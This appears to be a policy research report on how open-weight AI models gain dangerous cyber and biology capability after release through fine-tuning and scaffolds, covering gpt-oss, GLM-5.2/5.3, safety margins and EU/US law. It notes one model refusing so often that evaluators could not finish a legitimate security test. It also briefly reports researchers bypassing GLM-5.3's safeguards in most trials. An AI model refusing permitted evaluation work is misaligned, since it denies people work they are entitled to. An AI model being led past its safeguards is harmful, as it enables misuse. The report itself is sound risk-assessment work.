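METR judged that OpenAI had implemented eight of METR's 17 recommendations, and wrote that OpenAI claimed nine. The model card says OpenAI implemented 11 of the 22 recommendations from all three reviewers combined, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. The disagreement over METR's recommendations most likely comes from a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI lists this request as done, while METR lists it as only partly addressed, because OpenAI explained the purpose of ProtocolQA but never published the criteria.

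When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had recorded them. The public can see that the fine-tuned model was roughly as capable as o3, but without the thresholds it cannot check how far below High either model was. This seems a more serious weakness than any of the missing experiments, because even a perfect measurement of the model's ability would not reveal that margin.

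OpenAI turned down some other advice. One reviewer wanted it to choose the best of several attempts in every test, but OpenAI expected too little gain to justify rerunning all the tests. Another suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information.

METR also notes that the attacker model excludes a case in which a biology start-up with more money than the assumed attacker could retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and publish the new weights. Someone with malicious aims could then start from those weights at no cost. Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5 shows that companies do invest heavily in other developers' open models, although Cursor's purpose was a programming product.

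### gpt-oss after its release

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's test exactly because the company kept the fine-tuned weights and some of the questions private. But people have since gotten much better results from gpt-oss-120b on other tasks, as in the experiments that gave it repeated attempts at programming and mathematics contest problems.

Those experiments did not include the biology or security tests, so they are no evidence that a modified gpt-oss has exceeded the 2025 scores. OpenAI tried voting on the multiple-choice questions about practical biology know-how and found no benefit. In security, where a program can check whether an attempt worked, OpenAI's own estimate already implied a large gain from making hundreds of attempts.

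Repeating the study with late-2026 methods would be a useful check on the original forecast. The new study would use a stronger teacher, scaffolds that rewrite themselves, and several times more computation for the same money. It would matter less to an attacker, who could now start with a newer, more capable open model.

### What later developers tested

Few of the developers discussed here have followed OpenAI's example. One that did is Thinking Machines Lab, which ran a fine-tuning study before releasing its Inkling models in 2026. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without reporting any results on cybersecurity or safeguards, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It also published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Outsiders had to do the testing, and CAISI's assessment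 is dated 22 days after the weights became public.

CAISI downloaded the model's weights to its own servers, used Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced two of the company's published scores to check for errors. On the mathematics tests, Z.ai's recommended prompt alone changed scores by 5 to 10%. The table gives the two main security results. ExploitBench, which was also used to test Kimi K3, covers known browser flaws, and CTF-Archive is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

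| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, and about level with Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also found the two models about level on its short tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found GLM-5.2 strongest on well-defined technical problems.

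How often GLM-5.2 refused varied across evaluations. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests written by CAISI, but never refused in a trial of ten ExploitBench tasks. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its security and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the security test. These findings are compatible if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly when a request states a malicious purpose. They also suggest that refusals did little to lower its security scores.

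CAISI did not fine-tune GLM-5.2 to raise its ability, and did not test a version without refusals. AISI made no special effort to elicit the model's capabilities either. In biology, CAISI measured only how readily and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were right. These assessments are therefore narrower than OpenAI's. They give a good picture of the official version as downloaded, but do not show what a determined group could turn it into.

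Outside evaluators are also limited in what they can test before a model's weights are released. UK AISI and CAISI published their first assessment of Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due out. An evaluator with access only to a hosted model can try better scaffolds and more attempts, but it cannot retrain the weights unless the developer provides a way to do so. Worst-case fine-tuning before release therefore requires the developer to do it or cooperate with an evaluator.

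### GLM-5.3 as a test of the gpt-oss result

Two months after GLM-5.2, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which uses the same pre-trained model. According to Z.ai's account, as reported by noze, all of the gains came from post-training. Z.ai said in that account that security ability grew faster than it expected, and that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws. The AI Safety Institute, a Japanese government body, also found that the ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

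This time Z.ai did test for danger. Axios reported that the company announced the model in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part and that Z.ai published the model's scores on two security benchmarks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the controls in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their finding fits other evidence that refusals in open-weight models are easy to defeat.

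GLM-5.2 was already a well-trained agent, yet the further post-training that produced GLM-5.3 doubled its scores. That is hard to reconcile with a general rule that security training adds little to such models. Z.ai may have spent more than OpenAI's assumed attacker could, and it had a year of newer methods and data. The starting models also differed. GLM-5.2 already made partial progress on real browser flaws, while gpt-oss never completed even an easy network exercise unaided. Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to reward, so a model that sometimes succeeds at a dangerous task may have more to gain from fine-tuning than one that always fails. OpenAI's small security gains are therefore a poor guide to how much the same training would improve a stronger model.

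## Judging a model safe when it will improve later

OpenAI used worst-case fine-tuning to estimate what gpt-oss could do in August 2025. But people can keep modifying the model for years, so the decision to publish its weights also depended on a forecast of how much more capable later methods would make it.

### The release decision

Suppose a developer expresses a model's ability in a dangerous field as training compute, as in a compute-equivalent gain. Let *c* be the compute that matches the model's measured ability, and *T* the compute at which an unmodified model of the same kind would become dangerous. Let *G(h)* be the gain that fine-tuning, scaffolds and other enhancements will have added *h* years after release. The developer can then publish the weights if

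$$\Pr\big[c\,G(h)\ge T\big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where ε is the largest chance of crossing the threshold that the developer will accept. The ratio *T*/*c* is the safety margin.

For a closed model, *h* can be the time until the next test, because the developer can then add safeguards or withdraw the model. For an open-weight model, *h* lasts until newer models make the old one irrelevant or defences catch up, which may take years.

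*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. Waiting therefore keeps both options available. It is most valuable when the next few months are likely to reduce the uncertainty about *G*. Otherwise it mainly delays the benefits of release.

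A model might become dangerous once it performs as if it had been trained with ten times as much compute. After its release, one group could publish a fine-tuning method that improves the model as much as 5 times the training compute would, and another could publish a scaffold equivalent to 3 times. Neither is enough alone to make the model dangerous. If the gains multiply, the total is 15 times and the model is dangerous. If the scaffold only corrects mistakes that the fine-tuning already corrected, the total stays at 5 times.

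Many real combinations probably fall between these extremes. The total can be written as 5 × 3^*M*, where *M* is 1 if the gains multiply fully and 0 if the smaller one adds nothing. The model crosses the threshold when *M* is above about 0.63. A developer who thought every value of *M* from 0.3 to 0.8 equally likely would put the chance of crossing at about one in three.

The evidence on *M* is thin and mixed. In SWE-Master, the gains from reinforcement learning and from choosing among eight attempts overlapped almost completely. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, one scaffold had an estimated gain of about 400, another 4, and the two together about 1,850, slightly more than the product of their separate gains. Testers should therefore try enhancements in combination, since a model can pass tests with each one separately and still be dangerous when they are combined.

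### Forecasts of later gains

The HotpotQA estimates come from a March 2024 attempt to forecast *G* by Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. They did the work for SaferAI, which wanted to assess the risk of published or stolen weights. They took the techniques in the survey by Davidson and colleagues, added some newer ones, and used their own judgement to adjust each gain to an "average task". To combine five classes of technique, they ranked the gains from largest to smallest and calculated

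$$G=G_1\cdot G_2^{M}\cdot G_3^{M^2}\cdot G_4^{M^3}\cdot G_5^{M^4}.$$

With *M* set at 0.6, the total gain grew about tenfold a year. The table shows how the growth rate changes with *M* and what safety margin a developer would need if that rate continued.

| Value of *M* | Growth in one year | Margin for six months | Margin for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 times | 2 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 6 times | 2.5 | 40 |
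| 0.6 | 10 times | 3.2 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 40 times | 6.3 | 1,600 |

A developer that tests a closed model twice a year could use a margin between 2 and 6. Covering two years for an open-weight model would take a margin between 16 and 1,600, which is too wide a range to be very useful. Even with the middle figure of 100, a developer could publish only models with at most a hundredth of the compute at which danger begins.

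Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously. They said that the "average task" was ill-defined and that many of their inputs were guesses. Researchers had also spent more computation on enhancements over time, which makes the trend look steeper than it would be at a fixed budget. But the forecast probably left out many techniques that nobody had measured. Lifland and colleagues expected these errors to roughly cancel out.

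The two-year margins are probably too high, because gains on a single model should slow as people use up the easy improvements. Putting the latest totals from the forecast's table into the formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000, which is hard to believe. Lifland and colleagues point out that no enhancement could realistically make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming, which limits the possible gain on that task to less than 10,000.

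They recommended replacing the forecast with experiments that keep the model fixed, combine enhancements and record raw scores on tasks related to dangerous abilities. The programming and cybersecurity studies described earlier provide some of this evidence, but they rarely follow one model through several years of improvements.

### Safety margins in developers' policies

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a sixfold "scaling buffer" and tests every three months. At the forecast's central rate, later enhancements alone would use up a sixfold margin in about nine months. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company had found by October 2024 that its tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer. It also said its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as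 choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work.

The next versions relied on regular testing. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model could need a full assessment if its effective compute, a measure of progress on automated tests in risky fields, had increased fourfold, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect.

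In the full assessment, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely available enhancements. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and strengthen the safeguards. This standard is also sensible for open weights, if the developer applies it before release, because it takes foreseeable improvements into account.

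Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, replaces the preset safety levels with a requirement to argue that its models are safe. The company now publishes a risk report on all its publicly available models every three to six months, so it can regularly consider later gains in capability. Its rules for these reports set no numerical margin for such gains.

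OpenAI's margin for gpt-oss is unknown because the company keeps its biology thresholds private. METR (2025) suggested that a developer could at least give reviewers its current thresholds before each evaluation, which would make it harder to adjust the thresholds to fit the results.

Tse and colleagues recommend setting lower thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, and judging a model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it through fine-tuning. They sort models into three zones. A model in the green zone is suitable for full release only if the risk from modified versions is also acceptable. A model in the yellow zone should have a restricted or gradual release, and the release of a model in the red zone should be suspended. The framework sets no numerical margin and relies on overall judgement.

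They also recommend only simplified evaluation for models well below the closed frontier, which fits poorly with the rest of their approach. A model's rank at release can be a poor guide to what further training could achieve, as GLM-5.1's lead over GLM-5 on CyberGym suggests.

### Marginal risk and absolute risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors argued in 2024 that people should judge an open-weight release by its marginal risk. If an equally capable model is already free to download, withholding another one prevents little harm and gives up the benefits of openness. A rule based on absolute risk could stop a careful developer from publishing while a less careful rival supplied the same ability.

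Because a model can improve after release, judging whether it is safe is partly a question of timing. Suppose people could make a newly released model dangerous after 12 months and another open model equally dangerous after 15, while good defences will take 36 months. Releasing the new model then adds three months of danger. An assessment of absolute risk counts all 24 months between the new model becoming dangerous and the defences being ready, regardless of the other model.

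The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increases accumulate. If each new release is 1.6 times as capable in compute terms as the best existing open model, five successive releases multiply capability by more than ten. In the earlier example, that is enough to cross the danger threshold, even though no developer took a large step. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave a similar warning in the study that helped justify releasing gpt-oss, and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

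Later enhancements make the problem worse. When people improve an existing open model, they raise the baseline for judging the next release, which then appears to add less risk even though the total risk has grown.

A comparison made on release day can also go out of date in either direction. Suppose a new model scores 4 and its rival scores 3, on a scale where 10 is dangerous. If fine-tuning multiplies both scores by 5, they reach 20 and 15, so both models are dangerous and the new one adds little risk. But if fine-tuning only doubles the rival's score, the rival reaches 6 and only the new model is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be easier to fine-tune than others, which their benchmark scores did not capture. It would be better to fine-tune the rivals with the same budget and repeat the comparison as methods improve.

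Supporters of an absolute threshold can argue that the harm a model makes possible does not depend on who released a similar one first. The threshold also gives developers a point at which to stop, whereas if models are judged against those already available, each developer can use the previous release as an excuse. But one company's restraint achieves little if others keep releasing models above the threshold.

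Anthropic gives that difficulty as its reason for changing its policy in 2026. It had promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If it argues partly from marginal risk when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe its efforts to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

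Marginal risk is useful for estimating how much risk one release adds, but it cannot set a limit on total risk. Governments are better placed to set such a limit, although *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) finds no clear mechanism for acting on one. According to Zhang, the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recognised in a 2024 report that restricting open release is one of the strongest possible safeguards.

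### Releasing in stages

Developers can also delay publishing the weights while they learn more. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 first to vetted partners, then through an API, and finally as open weights.

A similar argument favours releasing an open model only after closed models with the same ability have been in use for a while. Defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can run an unrestricted version. Open models already lag closed ones by several months, which gives defenders some of this time. But they may get no warning of a specialised ability that outsiders add to an open model and that closed models do not offer.

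A short delay before release covers little of a model's later improvement. At the forecast's central rate of tenfold a year, a two-week delay like Z.ai's would cover a gain of only about 9%, while a six-month delay would cover a 3.2-fold gain. What people do during the delay therefore matters more than the delay itself. If outsiders can only send prompts to the model, the developer learns little about what fine-tuning could add.

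A supervised fine-tuning service would be more informative. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using such a service as a step towards open release would normally not restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. The developer could then measure how much outsiders improve the model while the weights are still under its control. The service would not reveal methods that people invent later, and someone with a dangerous plan could wait for the full release.

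Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of the network on the developer's server while users run the rest. This would prevent users from running the whole model privately, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Encryption that lets a developer control every use currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than the models discussed here.

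### Releasing openly and strengthening defences

Some people accept that dangerous abilities will spread and would rather publish models and prepare for the consequences. Better software security and checks on orders for synthetic DNA protect against misuse of any model, including those that are stolen or already public. These measures also don't require anyone to predict which model will cross a threshold, or when.

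Open weights can help with this preparation. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run and adapt the models on their own computers, so they depend less on a few companies. Later gains also help defenders, since a company that fine-tunes a model to find flaws in its own code benefits from the same improvements in training as an attacker.

Attackers may benefit from AI sooner than defenders, because an attacker needs only one successful method, while defenders have to protect many systems and may not trust an unreliable AI tool with the most important ones. Zhang cites early polling in which experts tended to think AI would favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term. Defence is worth funding whatever happens to open weights, but that funding justifies releasing a particular model only if the defences will be ready before people can make the model dangerous.

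Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes combining stronger safeguards, a more resilient society and clear thresholds for open release. It warns that a single case of misuse could end open release altogether, so supporters of open models also have reason to want a safety margin.

### Who could improve the model

The size of *G* depends on who is doing the improving. Tse and colleagues divide possible users into four groups:

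- Ordinary users rely on existing software and published ways around safeguards.
- Skilled developers can fine-tune with public tools, such as LoRA, on a single multi-GPU machine.
- Professional teams can do full fine-tuning and build complex agents.
- Well-resourced groups have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

Novices can download what professional teams publish, so a developer that considers only what a novice could do alone will underestimate the capabilities novices will eventually have.

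Zhang's more detailed 2026 proposal would have a developer describe the attackers it is worried about before testing, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Zhang compares this to medical researchers registering their plans before a trial. The proposal would make tests easier to compare and stop a developer from choosing a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

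OpenAI specified its attacker's skill, data and computing budget, but not how long the attacker could wait. An attacker who waits two years can use better teacher models and two more years of published methods at no cost.

### Audits with full access

The UK AI Security Institute rates filtering the training data and auditing with full access to a model's weights as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk. Auditors with this access can fine-tune the model and examine its internal activity.

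Such tests give a better lower bound on what outsiders could extract, not the upper bound that Tse and colleagues describe, because someone may later find a method that the auditor did not try. Casper and colleagues list several methods that researchers have rarely tested against protected models, including merging, compression and distillation. They also say that researchers poorly understand how far simple modifications can raise an open model's ability above its advertised level.

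As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four standards for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

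### Testing again after release

Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training data, post-training methods, model design, tool use or form of release. If developers retest only after their own changes, they will miss most of the later gains described here. An open-weight model also needs tests at fixed intervals, and again whenever outsiders publish a much better scaffold, training method or teacher model.

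Such a test can give a warning, although it cannot bring the weights back. Suppose a model was released with a tenfold margin, and a test finds that the best available methods have already produced a sevenfold gain. If the gain grows tenfold a year, the model would cross the threshold in about eight weeks. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws, and laboratories that make DNA could tighten their checks. A test every six months could easily miss this period.

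A warning can also prompt hosting sites to remove the original model and any dangerous fine-tunes. Investigators can look for those fine-tunes with methods that infer from the weights alone which model another descends from, but they cannot see copies that people keep private. Davidson and colleagues expect enhancements to be hard to govern because so many people can make them.

Repeated tests would also improve later release decisions. If a developer forecasts a threefold gain and measures a tenfold one a year later, it should use a larger margin for its next model. Testers could publish the size of the gain without publishing the method. Anyone with the weights, enough computing power and suitable tests can repeat this work, so the developer need not do it itself.

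## What the law says about modified models

If someone fine-tunes a published model and makes it dangerous, a regulator could hold the original developer, the person who fine-tuned it, or both responsible. European and American laws put most duties on the original developer. Someone who modifies a model takes on similar duties only after using far more computation than most of the projects described so far used.

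### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. These rules impose duties on a model's provider, the person or organisation that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name. Publishing a model's weights free of charge can count as placing it on the market. The rules also apply to providers outside the EU.

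Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add other models.

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) said this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission expected few current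 modifications to reach the threshold, and said its approach might change.

Modifiers who exceed the threshold have to document only their changes and new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties.

The threshold never applies to the original developer. The law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that any later training by that developer is part of the same model's lifecycle. GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 share a pre-trained model, so they would probably be one model in law, despite their 25-point difference on CyberGym.

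For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching the threshold takes about 2.3 million GPU-hours. The table compares this with the projects described earlier, assuming a price of $2 per GPU-hour. Reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently, so the figures for it are probably too high.

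| Threshold or project | GPU-hours | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of 10²⁵ operations | 2,300,000 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $4.6 million |
| INTELLECT-3, including experiments | 750,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $1.5 million |
| The attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss | 500,000 | 7.2 × 10²³ | $1 million |
| VibeThinker-1.5B | 3,900 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | $7,800 |
| Skywork-SWE fine-tune | 96 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $192 |

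The Skywork-SWE fine-tune raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.2% to 38.0%, using about one 24,000th of the compute at the legal threshold. That fraction assumes the Qwen model took 10²⁵ operations to train. It may have taken fewer, which would lower the threshold, but even with a tenth as many, the fine-tune would have used only about one 2,400th of the threshold amount.

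OpenAI's worst-case attacker would also stay below the threshold, which is 700,000 GPU-hours for gpt-oss-120b. INTELLECT-3 may have come closer to its threshold, a third of its starting model's training compute, because that model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

If modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP. For any other model, it is one third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 23,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $46,000. A medium-sized project could therefore become a provider mainly because the original developer had published too little about its training.

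If three groups modify a model in turn and each adds 20% of the original compute, none of them crosses the rule's threshold, although together they have added 60%. The Act also defines placing a model on the market as a commercial activity, so someone who modifies a model at home and keeps it private does not become a provider.

### What the original developer must allow for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of systemic-risk models a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show compliance another way.

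Signatories must test models with up-to-date elicitation methods, including fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and extra inference-time compute where appropriate. This testing must at least match what the relevant attackers could do, which comes close to requiring worst-case fine-tuning. Signatories must also consider the software that people are likely to build around the model.

The Code also requires a safety margin, which developers' own policies have mostly left to the developer's discretion. The margin must allow for capability improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, but developers must give details of it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also tell the office the foreseeable conditions under which their safety argument would no longer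 hold. The AI Office should therefore be able to check the distance between a model's score and the threshold, which OpenAI kept private for gpt-oss.

After release, developers must gather information about what their models can do. Suggested methods include checking public leaderboards and watching software repositories and forums. Developers must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

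The Code requires a developer to update its safety report if it has good reason to think that the report's argument no longer holds. Such reasons include further post-training, new tools, more inference-time compute and better evaluation methods. The Code thus covers later gains from any source, while the one-third rule counts only training.

### How far open-weight developers are exempt

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to supply technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. To qualify, they must publish the weights along with information on the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use or a special licence for companies with many users disqualifies a model, but narrow safety restrictions may be acceptable.

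These exemptions end once a model has systemic risk. The Code then gives open-weight developers one clear concession on security against theft. They need to protect a model's weights only until they publish them, and this part of the Code does not require them to protect the model at all if a more capable open-weight model is already available.

The duties that apply after release are less suited to open-weight models. If a risk becomes unacceptable, the listed responses include withdrawing or recalling the model, but this cannot remove existing copies. Özcan and colleagues note that open-weight models are difficult to monitor, so the Code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning downstream users.

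Time limits weaken monitoring further. Under the Code, monitoring lasts until the model is retired from the market, but people can keep using and improving a retired model. Developers must write a new report every six months only for their most capable models. An older model can therefore lose this regular review when its successor appears, although the developer must still act if it learns that the old safety argument has failed.

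### What is in force in Europe

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The Commission can now demand information, test models and require corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their safety duties.

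Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission also says in the FAQ that its guidelines, including the one-third rule, are not legally binding. It will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models. Providers can rely on the Code for now, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following such standards would.

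### American laws

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made original developers responsible for many later versions of their models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Derivatives included unmodified copies, some fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software, so the bill could have applied to models combined with scaffolds.

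Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have taken over responsibility from the original developer. By the estimate used above, that much compute would cost about $42 million. Below that level, the original developer would have remained responsible for changes it could not control, which worried supporters of open weights. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled.

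Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

Its successor, SB 53, in force since January 2026, places no general duty of care on developers for derivatives. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold.

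An outsider who downloaded the same model and added the same training probably would not become a frontier developer, because the definition appears to require that the developer itself used enough computation, and the outsider would have supplied only 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Frontier developers must publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification requires new disclosures.

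New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Even that version would not have covered SERA, which cost $2,000. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's and placed the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is similar but adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Both laws are therefore unlikely to apply to small groups that modify downloaded models.

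A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Tests in this period are the last that can affect whether an open-weight model is released. But a foreign developer might not take part, and the government could then test the model only after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

### Compute thresholds and actual gains

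All these rules use training compute as a rough sign of danger. Assuming the same estimated chip speed, gpt-oss-120b took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is less than a third of the European threshold for presuming systemic risk and about 3% of California's threshold, yet OpenAI thought the model capable enough to warrant testing with worst-case fine-tuning. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, but California's definition has no such exception.

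The threshold for modifiers misses even more capability gains. Distillation from a strong teacher can take only a few hundred GPU-hours. Better scaffolds and more attempts require no training, so they can't cross a threshold based on training compute. Even if a scaffold doubled a model's score, as one may have done for gpt-oss-120b, the scaffold's developer would not become the provider of a new model.

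The builder of a scaffold may have other duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that changing an AI system can trigger new requirements, for example if someone adapts it for a use the Act classes as high-risk. But those requirements depend on how people use the system, so a general programming agent could become much better at finding security flaws without triggering them. Most of the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

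Regulators could look at what a modified model does instead of how much training it received. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025) compares direct measurements of changed behaviour with proxies such as fine-tuning compute and data. Direct measurement could catch the Skywork-SWE fine-tune. It would also catch many harmless changes, such as teaching a model a new language, unless the test focused on dangerous abilities.

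### The burden of wider rules

The Commission defends its high threshold by arguing that most people should be free to adapt models without heavy regulation. Most of the community fine-tunes that Kahana and colleagues tested were worse than the official versions, which supports this view. If everyone who uploads a fine-tune had to run biology and cybersecurity tests, the tests would often cost far more than the fine-tuning itself. The requirement would also do little to stop attackers, who can keep their modified models private.

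That is a good argument against regulating everyone who modifies a model, but it doesn't rule out a narrower duty. A law could apply only to organisations that publish a modified model and have reason to think it is much better than the original at a dangerous task. Companies such as Cursor and Prime Intellect, which already spend heavily on training and testing, could probably comply.

A narrower duty would still not cover people who publish only training data or a scaffold, which others can use to improve a model themselves. So the original developer's safety margin would still have to account for most later gains in capability.
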